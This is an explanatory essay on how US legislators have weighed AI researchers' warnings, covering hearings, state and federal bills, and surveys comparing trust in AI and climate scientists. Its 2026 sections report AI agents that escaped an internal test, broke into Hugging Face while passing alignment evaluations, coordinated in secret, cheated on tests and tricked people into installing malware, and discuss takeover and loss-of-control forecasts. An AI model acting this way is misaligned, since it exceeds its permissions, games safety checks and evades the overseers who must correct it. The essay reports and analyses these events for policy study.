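A Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, held two widely watched hearings on AI in 2023. The witnesses on 16 May included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. On 25 July the senators heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two academic computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

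| Witness | Reported as fact | Thought possible or likely | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | A chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist | People will use such systems to manipulate elections and markets | A safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs |
| Altman | OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it | The technology could "go quite wrong" | Licences for the most capable models, safety standards and outside audits |
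| Amodei | AI could fill in some of the hard steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably | It might fill in all of them within two to three years | Tighter security for chips and models, and tests before release |
| Bengio | AI had advanced faster than he and many colleagues expected | Human-level AI could arrive within a few years or decades | Regulation, and much more research on safety and on defences against rogue AI |
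| Russell | Developers don't understand how their models work inside | Machines will eventually be more powerful than people | A right to know when one is talking to a machine, and a compulsory "kill switch" for systems that break into other computers |

Amodei separated the three kinds of claim most clearly. He told the senators what Anthropic had found in a six-month study with biosecurity experts, said the two-to-three-year figure was an extrapolation, and listed his proposals. But the senators had to take the finding largely on trust, since publishing the details might have helped someone build a weapon. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That roughly fits his forecast, although "could not rule out" is weaker than "can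 fill in all the steps", and Anthropic was judging its own model.

Altman was the least forthcoming about his forecast. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. When they asked again, Altman said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

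Altman's request for licences surprised Senator Dick Durbin, who couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Critics suspected that Altman wanted licences to keep out smaller competitors, though he asked the senators not to burden small companies or open-source developers. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may honestly have changed his mind, but senators who had accepted his first position as an expert's conclusion would have had to decide which position reflected his expertise.

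Bengio gave a wide range for the arrival of human-level AI and said the short end worried him most, because governments would need more time than that to prepare. This is the reasoning behind inductive risk, and he stated it openly. Russell's proposed right to know whether one is interacting with a machine didn't depend on any forecast, so a senator who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still have voted for it.

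Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing body that September, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress passed no law based on the hearings.

### California's SB 1047

State legislators moved faster. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democrat in the California Senate, introduced SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued those who didn't.

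In August, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. They called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it let companies assess their own risks and did not require them to get a licence.

Three equally prominent researchers opposed it:

- Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image collection ImageNet helped to start the boom in neural networks, argued that developers would stop sharing their models if they were liable for what others did with them, and that universities and small companies would suffer most.
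- Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning project, objected to regulating a technology instead of its uses. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a bomb.
- Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk and would damage innovation.

LeCun disagreed with Hinton about the danger itself. Li and Ng mainly predicted that the bill would do harm, which is a claim about companies and courts. Experts on neural networks have no special knowledge of how liability affects investment, so Hinton's reassurance and Li's alarm on that question both deserve less weight than their reputations suggest. Lessig was the only one of the seven with expertise in law.

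Researchers on both sides also had possible conflicts of interest. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored the bill, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave up his stake in an AI safety company that summer after critics said he stood to profit.

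Disagreement about the danger was not by itself a reason to reject the bill. Suppose a legislator gives equal weight to an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another who puts it at zero. The average is 5%, which is still alarming. If the bill would remove one-hundredth of that risk, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

Removing some of the risk might be very valuable, but if the bill would remove none of it, the bill would not have that benefit even if Hinton is right about the danger. Legislators therefore needed to know how well the bill would work, and on that question the scientists' letters contained much more opinion than evidence.

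Politicians cited whichever scientists agreed with them. Wiener cited Hinton and Bengio, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, cited Li when she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used for anything risky. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

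Newsom then asked Li and two other scholars to lead a group to study the question. The group reported in June 2025 and recommended more openness, including reports of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Write and follow one | Publish and follow one |
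| **Duty to prevent critical harm** | Yes | No |
| **Ability to shut the model down** | Yes | No |
| **Yearly outside audit** | Yes | No |
| **Report safety incidents** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Protect whistleblowers** | Yes | Yes |

Disclosure is a sensible compromise for legislators whose experts disagree. It imposes little burden if LeCun is right, and it produces evidence that could show which experts are right. But if Hinton is right and the first clear evidence is a disaster, disclosure would be a poor substitute for prevention.

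### A private briefing for senators

By September 2026 legislators had a more concrete reason to worry. During an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents had reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 3 September Wiener and four other state legislators called on AI companies to slow down, citing reports of agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They were therefore already alarmed when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later.

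The day after Coxon's post, Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Senator Bernie Sanders would hold a briefing for senators of both parties. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra were due to speak in private for an hour on 16 September, with nobody from the AI companies present. Cotra is an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach.

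The briefing evidently took place, because *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) refers to it three days later. By then Tegmark was calling for an "FDA for AI", named after the US agency that approves drugs. Marcus had asked for something similar in 2023.

The three speakers seemed suited to the three kinds of claim. Cotra could describe what had happened, Hinton could say how likely he thought a catastrophe was, and Tegmark could argue for a policy. Since they spoke in private, the public can't judge whether they kept to those roles or how they handled objections. It is also unclear whether the briefing changed Sanders's mind. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that a week later he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency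 for advanced AI. But he had already spoken of "extraordinary dangers" when he announced the briefing.

### The New York City Council hearing

The hearing on 5 October was public, and all 51 members of the New York City Council could take part for the first time since 2022. They were considering ten bills on AI. Coxon testified voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena, a legal order to appear. A subpoena can make it easier for former employees to discuss matters their old employers would prefer to keep private, though both men had already criticised the industry publicly.

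Coxon said he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

Coxon's statement sounds far more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but the two are compatible. If the chance of losing control is 50% and one in five such losses leads to extinction, the chance of extinction is:

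0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%

Coxon also set no deadline in that sentence and made his forecast conditional on "the current path". The condition is fair, since he was asking the council to change the path, but it makes the forecast hard to test. After almost any new law, he could say that the path had changed.

The three men's evidence was mostly about how AI companies work. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". He was in a position to know, but careless checking would lead to the loss of human control only if several other things also went wrong, and he did not estimate how likely each was.

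Kokotajlo's argument was the easiest to check. He said the industry was bad at noticing misaligned AI and likely to get worse, citing the Hugging Face break-in. The agents responsible had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", he said, yet they had coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. This is good evidence that a model can pass the tests and still do something its makers would have forbidden, but little evidence of how harmful the next failure would be. He compared the field to psychology rather than engineering, because developers train AI systems instead of designing them, and he feared that companies would mistake "duct tape" for a solution.

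Turner described trying to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that, he said, had no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, but Google signed before the executives had finished reviewing them. If Turner's account is accurate, it is a reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves, but it doesn't show how likely a takeover is.

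The three were fairly clear about which of their statements were opinions. Coxon said "I think", for example, and Turner said "roughly". But nobody explained how their observations led to their probabilities, so a council member who accepted all the observations could still have reached a very different probability.

### What the companies answered

The council had called Altman and other company heads, according to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026). The companies chose less senior people. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists policy staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the head of the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and Julie Menin, the council's speaker, planned to go to court over its absence.

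Stan (2026) reports in *More likely than not that humanity loses control* that Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best".

Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged, because a company can decide to be careful without a precise number, just as a researcher can give a warning without one. Dwyer also said that nobody should train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control, a standard close to the one in the 2023 letter calling for a pause. But she needed to explain how OpenAI could make such a case when, by Kokotajlo's account, its tests had missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

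ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the companies' representatives were open to some of the council's ideas. The bills, still proposals at the time of the hearing, would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of any fines. At the same hearing, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, urged the council to deal with the harms AI was already doing to New Yorkers (EPIC, 2026). A disclosure rule could serve both her purpose and Coxon's.

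### Congress after the warnings

The first reactions in Washington crossed party lines. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, said that Washington needed to "wake up", and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, asked for a special session on AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes new interest in several older bills, and other members wrote new ones. By the end of September these were the main proposals:

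| Main sponsors | What they proposed | Progress by 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors had asked for a vote |
| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | A kill switch that a person can activate | House leaders planned no action before the November election |
| Trahan (Democrat) and Obernolte (Republican) | The Frontier Act, a comprehensive AI law | The same |
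| Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency | Unveiled on 23 September |
| Warner and Schatz (Democrats) | A safety board with enforceable standards and access to new models 45 days before release | Blocked in the Senate |
| Cruz (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Rules on catastrophic risks | Talks at a standstill |

The last of these had looked the most promising. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Nineteen days later, Ted Cruz said the senators still had no agreement, and there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

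Mark Warner tried to pass his own bill that day by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. Cruz said that he shared the concerns about safety, but that the bill gave too much power to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and that a federal law should also deal with the growing number of different state laws. No probability estimate from Hinton or Coxon could settle how much power the Commerce Department should have. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) also quotes Brian Schatz, who doubted that companies about to go public would regulate themselves.

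At the White House, also on 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary commitment that made each company responsible for developing its technology safely. The document said that turning its steps into law might make sense "over time". When a reporter asked why people should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

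Congress had still not acted by late November, when more insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios they feared their companies' newest models might not be safe to release. Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year, Kelly asked for independent examiners inside the companies, and Sanders wanted an immediate pause (Mills 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

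In their September letter, Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacking incidents, which they said had removed "lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. In November, Kelly and Sanders instead pointed out that the people building AI were afraid of it. Anyone can investigate a hacking incident, but senators who are asked to act on AI developers' fear have to decide whether to trust those developers.

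## How the position of AI researchers differs from that of climate scientists

Senators can't decide whether to believe AI developers from the climate debate alone. Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists well before the warnings of September 2026. AI researchers also disagree far more about the danger than climate scientists do, and many of them earn their living from the technology they warn about.

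### Trust and politics

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys in which American adults rated climate scientists in November 2023, and both AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each survey had between 1,500 and 1,750 respondents.

The 13 questions covered five qualities. Credibility meant being competent, being trustworthy and sharing the respondent's values. Prudence meant not feeling superior, not cutting corners and not creating unintended consequences. The other three were freedom from bias, self-correction (catching mistakes and preventing fraud) and benefit to the country and to people like the respondent. Higher scores on the five-point scale were always more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means respondents think the scientists cause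 them.

| | Climate scientists (2023) | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credibility:** competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| **Credibility:** trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| **Prudence:** unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| **Unbiasedness:** in their own area | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| **Self-correction:** mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
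| **Benefit:** to the country | 3.50 | 3.37 | 3.87 |

AI scientists had the lowest overall rating in both years. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to unintended consequences, on which AI scientists got their worst score. But they trailed climate scientists by almost as much on trustworthiness (0.65 points) as on unintended consequences (0.66), and they trailed scientists in general by more on trustworthiness than on unintended consequences. People seem to doubt AI scientists themselves as well as the effects of their work.

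These doubts affect how people respond to a researcher's warning in different ways. Someone who thinks AI science has unintended consequences already partly agrees with Jacob Coxon. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024), 59% of Americans agreed that AI scientists create such consequences, compared with 40% for climate scientists. However, someone who distrusts AI scientists may ignore their warnings as well as their reassurances.

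AI scientists are rated less trustworthy than climate scientists by about 16% of the length of the scale. In the experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, people rated the arrested activist's findings below the helpful teacher's by 14% of the length of a different scale. The questions differed, but AI scientists seem to start out roughly as far behind climate scientists as the activist was behind the teacher.

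AI researchers have the advantage that opinions of them depend much less on politics. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, compared with 2% for AI scientists in 2025.

Dror Walter said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. The last survey covered there came 19 months before President Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll taken after his remark, in which people in both parties still worried about AI. In all, 64% thought it was developing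 too fast, and few thought either party was better at handling it. This could change, as party differences in trust in science have. Republicans trusted science more than Democrats did until about 2000 but now trust it far less, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Strange New Politics of Science*.

### Why a median is not a consensus

Climate scientists largely agree that human activity is causing global warming. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues examined the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change. Of those that took a position on the cause of recent warming, 97% attributed it to human activity. Critics objected that two-thirds of the abstracts took no position, but researchers seldom restate what their field considers settled. Krista Myers and colleagues avoided this problem by asking scientists directly, and reported in 2021 that 91% of 2,780 Earth scientists thought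 human activity was causing most of the warming, as did nearly all of those who had published the most on climate change.

AI researchers have answered a different kind of question. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%. We can't compare that 5% with Cook's 97%, because the 97% is a share of papers and the 5% is a probability. A median also doesn't tell us how far people agree. Suppose two fields have 100 researchers each:

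| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers** | All 100 say 5% | 49 say 0%, 2 say 5%, 49 say 30% |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% |
| **Mean** | 5% | About 15% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% in the real survey, so AI researchers are much more like Field B.

Some advocates nevertheless say that AI researchers agree about the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to "a broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Part of its evidence is that 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that this share was as high as 51%, depending on the question, but that is still only about half.

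Prominent individuals are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the risk from AI that range from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun. The first is about 10,000 times the second. By comparison, James Hansen's estimate of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide is at the high end of the published range and is 1.5 times the IPCC's.

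In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for probabilities because they think it hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024 they asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Existential risk made up 3.4% of the answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Also counting every answer about alignment, advanced AI, disempowerment or general safety would raise the existential risk share to at most 12%.

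This is consistent with Grace's survey, because a researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The answers also date from two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Grace defends the 2023 survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15% of the researchers her team contacted took part, compared with about 4% for O'Donovan's. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, so a worried minority can't have produced the result. This answers the charge of bias well, but it makes the 5% less impressive as expert opinion, because many of the experts had hardly thought about the question. Grace accepts that the answers are rough guesses but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. Second, policymakers have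 to guess about the future anyway, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

How a question is worded can also change the answers greatly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median forecast for human-level AI moved by more than 69 years when the question was about automating all labour instead.

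In climate science, agreement is strongest among specialists. The pattern may be similar in AI, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey can't show whether the arguments persuade people who study them or whether people who already find them persuasive choose to study them.

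The newest surveys mostly do not measure how likely AI researchers think human extinction is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and losses that large have happened many times. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. People can favour that policy without expecting extinction. As recently as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as its human benchmark.

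It would be fairer to compare these answers with climate scientists' estimates of the chance that warming will end civilisation, on which they would probably disagree too. A warning also doesn't need a consensus. If all AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%, they would agree that it was unlikely, but most people would still want action to address the risk.

### Evidence about something that hasn't happened

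There has never been an AI catastrophe, so AI researchers have nothing like Hansen's temperature record to measure it against. The lack of a catastrophe so far isn't very reassuring either. If the risk were the same every year, four safe years since the release of ChatGPT would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above:

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53, or 53%

Even this assumes that past AI systems are a guide to future ones, which is exactly what worried researchers doubt.

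AI researchers rely instead on theoretical arguments and smaller failures. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently capable machine could help design a better one, which could then help with the next. If this happened quickly, people might have no time to correct a mistake in a system's goals. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that such an acceleration could go "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

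The best-known failure is the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work afterwards. Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, had by then joined OpenAI. He wrote that losing control was "entirely possible" if nobody acted, and described agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks.

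Sceptics can accept all this evidence and still reject the conclusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that helps with research from a reliable cycle in which AI keeps improving itself with little human direction. Evidence that AI helps with research is not evidence of such a cycle. The distinction is sound, but one reason to doubt the cycle was that AI struggled with long, complex tasks, and that limitation is shrinking quickly. A break-in at one company also does not show that AI agents could defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

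Other sceptics expect AI to be powerful but manageable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it a "normal technology", and O'Donovan and colleagues think most researchers' worries fit that view. Nearly a quarter of the answers in their survey were about how people use AI, for example maliciously or uncritically.

Climate scientists can test their models against past temperatures. AI researchers can't test a prediction of extinction, but they can test predictions about the steps that might lead to it. If someone had predicted in 2023 that AI agents would score well on safety tests and then secretly coordinate to hack another company, the Hugging Face incident would have been strong support for their theory. If researchers published such predictions in advance, with dates, outsiders could check them much as they can check Hansen's three scenarios.

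Outsiders also have less access to the evidence in AI than in climate science. Phil Jones was wrong to refuse requests for temperature data, but the inquiry that criticised him could reconstruct the warming trend from public sources. Nobody can repeat OpenAI's internal test without the company's help. AI companies sometimes have a better reason for secrecy than Jones did, but the public still has to take more on trust.

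### Warning people about your own product

Few climate scientists profit from fossil fuels. Critics say they exaggerate to win research grants, but grants are a much weaker financial interest than shares in an AI company. Many of the people who warn about AI also build it, including several who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

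Psychologists have found that people can gain credibility by speaking against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview about the power of the courts. A convicted criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken later explained such results by proposing that when a speaker says something listeners wouldn't expect from their interests or background, listeners are more likely to attribute the statement to the evidence. In a 2018 study by Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs, corrections of climate misinformation similarly worked best when they came from Republicans.

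An AI developer should benefit in the same way, but only if listeners think the warning is against the developer's interest. It clearly was for Coxon, who gave up shares. It is less clear for the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, because they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down. A slowdown that applies to all companies leaves none of them behind its rivals and may protect the current leaders. China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, and someone who sees it that way won't believe the Americans are acting against their own interest.

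Heads of AI companies have a harder time seeming sincere. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned risks of about 10–25% and kept building. They could still be sincere. For example, one of them might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if his company leaves the race and 19% if it stays and works more carefully. Staying would then be the better choice, though both risks are appalling. But each of his rivals can make the same argument, and outsiders can't check the one-point difference it depends on.

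The rival explanation is that warnings serve the companies by impressing investors and encouraging rules that small competitors can't afford. O'Donovan and colleagues provide some evidence against it. Researchers who worked in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, which we would not expect if companies encouraged their staff to spread fear. However, the survey covered all kinds of firms, and the leading AI companies may be different.

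Declaring an interest doesn't solve the problem. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser, who earned more if the estimate was high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even more inflated advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. A senator who learns that a witness owns AI shares also can't easily tell whether the shares would make the witness exaggerate the danger or play it down.

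### The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. The series began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
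|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Assess research on climate change, its effects and possible responses | Assess what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and possible safeguards |
| **Authorship** | Hundreds of scientists in several working groups | More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio |
| **Role of governments** | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who give technical feedback |
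| **Policy advice** | Describes options without prescribing one | Makes no specific recommendations |
| **Timing** | A full assessment every five to eight years | Two editions in about a year, with shorter updates |

The advisers come from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says they gave "technical feedback only", so no government could hold up the text over a single word, as Saudi Arabia did in Madrid in 1995. But governments can more easily ignore conclusions they never approved. When Timothy Wirth announced in 1996 that the United States would support binding limits on emissions, he could quote a report that American delegates had helped to approve.

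AI experts have very different opinions about the danger of AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as contributors, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which makes it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one faction.

Bengio's position is more awkward because he leads a report that recommends no policies, but has personally backed California's SB 1047 and signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Gavin Schmidt would probably approve, since Bengio is open about his values. Tamsin Edwards would worry that readers can't separate his role as chairman from his campaigning. Critics accused Ben Santer of distorting a chapter for political purposes even though he had not recommended any policy. The same accusation would be much easier to make against Bengio.

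### Which climate findings apply to AI

Post and Bienzeisler's results are probably the most applicable to AI researchers, because their study covered disputes about schools and wolves as well as climate. With the same evidence and the same proposed law, an AI researcher will probably lose less trust by admitting that there are other considerations than by claiming that science requires the law. People's existing opinions will also affect how they judge the researcher. Researchers who call for slowing AI down may risk fairly little trust, since most Americans already think it is developing too fast, though they wouldn't necessarily support a ban.

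The finding that academics lose credibility when they take a party's side should also apply to AI researchers, since Alabrese and colleagues studied academics in many fields. AI researchers may even have more to lose, because prominent ones who endorsed a Democrat could help create a partisan divide that barely existed in early 2025, whereas a climate scientist who does so confirms what many conservatives already suspect.

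The reassuring results about mild advocacy are less useful for AI researchers. Dave Wilson, the invented climate scientist, owned no shares in a company that produced carbon dioxide, and people rated him with the reputation of climate scientists in mind. We can't infer from those ratings how people would react when an employee of Anthropic asks for a law that would also affect Anthropic's competitors. The effect on colleagues could also differ, because a researcher's warning that makes people think worse of AI scientists in general may also make them more willing to believe that AI is dangerous.

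AI researchers may also be less able than climate scientists to recover from criticism. Hansen's critics could compare his forecast with each year's temperature, and after three decades his successor could show that the main conclusion was right. If a researcher correctly puts the chance of extinction by a certain date at 10%, there is a 90% chance that the researcher will appear to have been wrong. If extinction does happen, nobody will be alive to acknowledge that the warning was justified. If humanity survives to 2031, many people will call Coxon's warning a false alarm, even if warnings like it helped to prevent the disaster.
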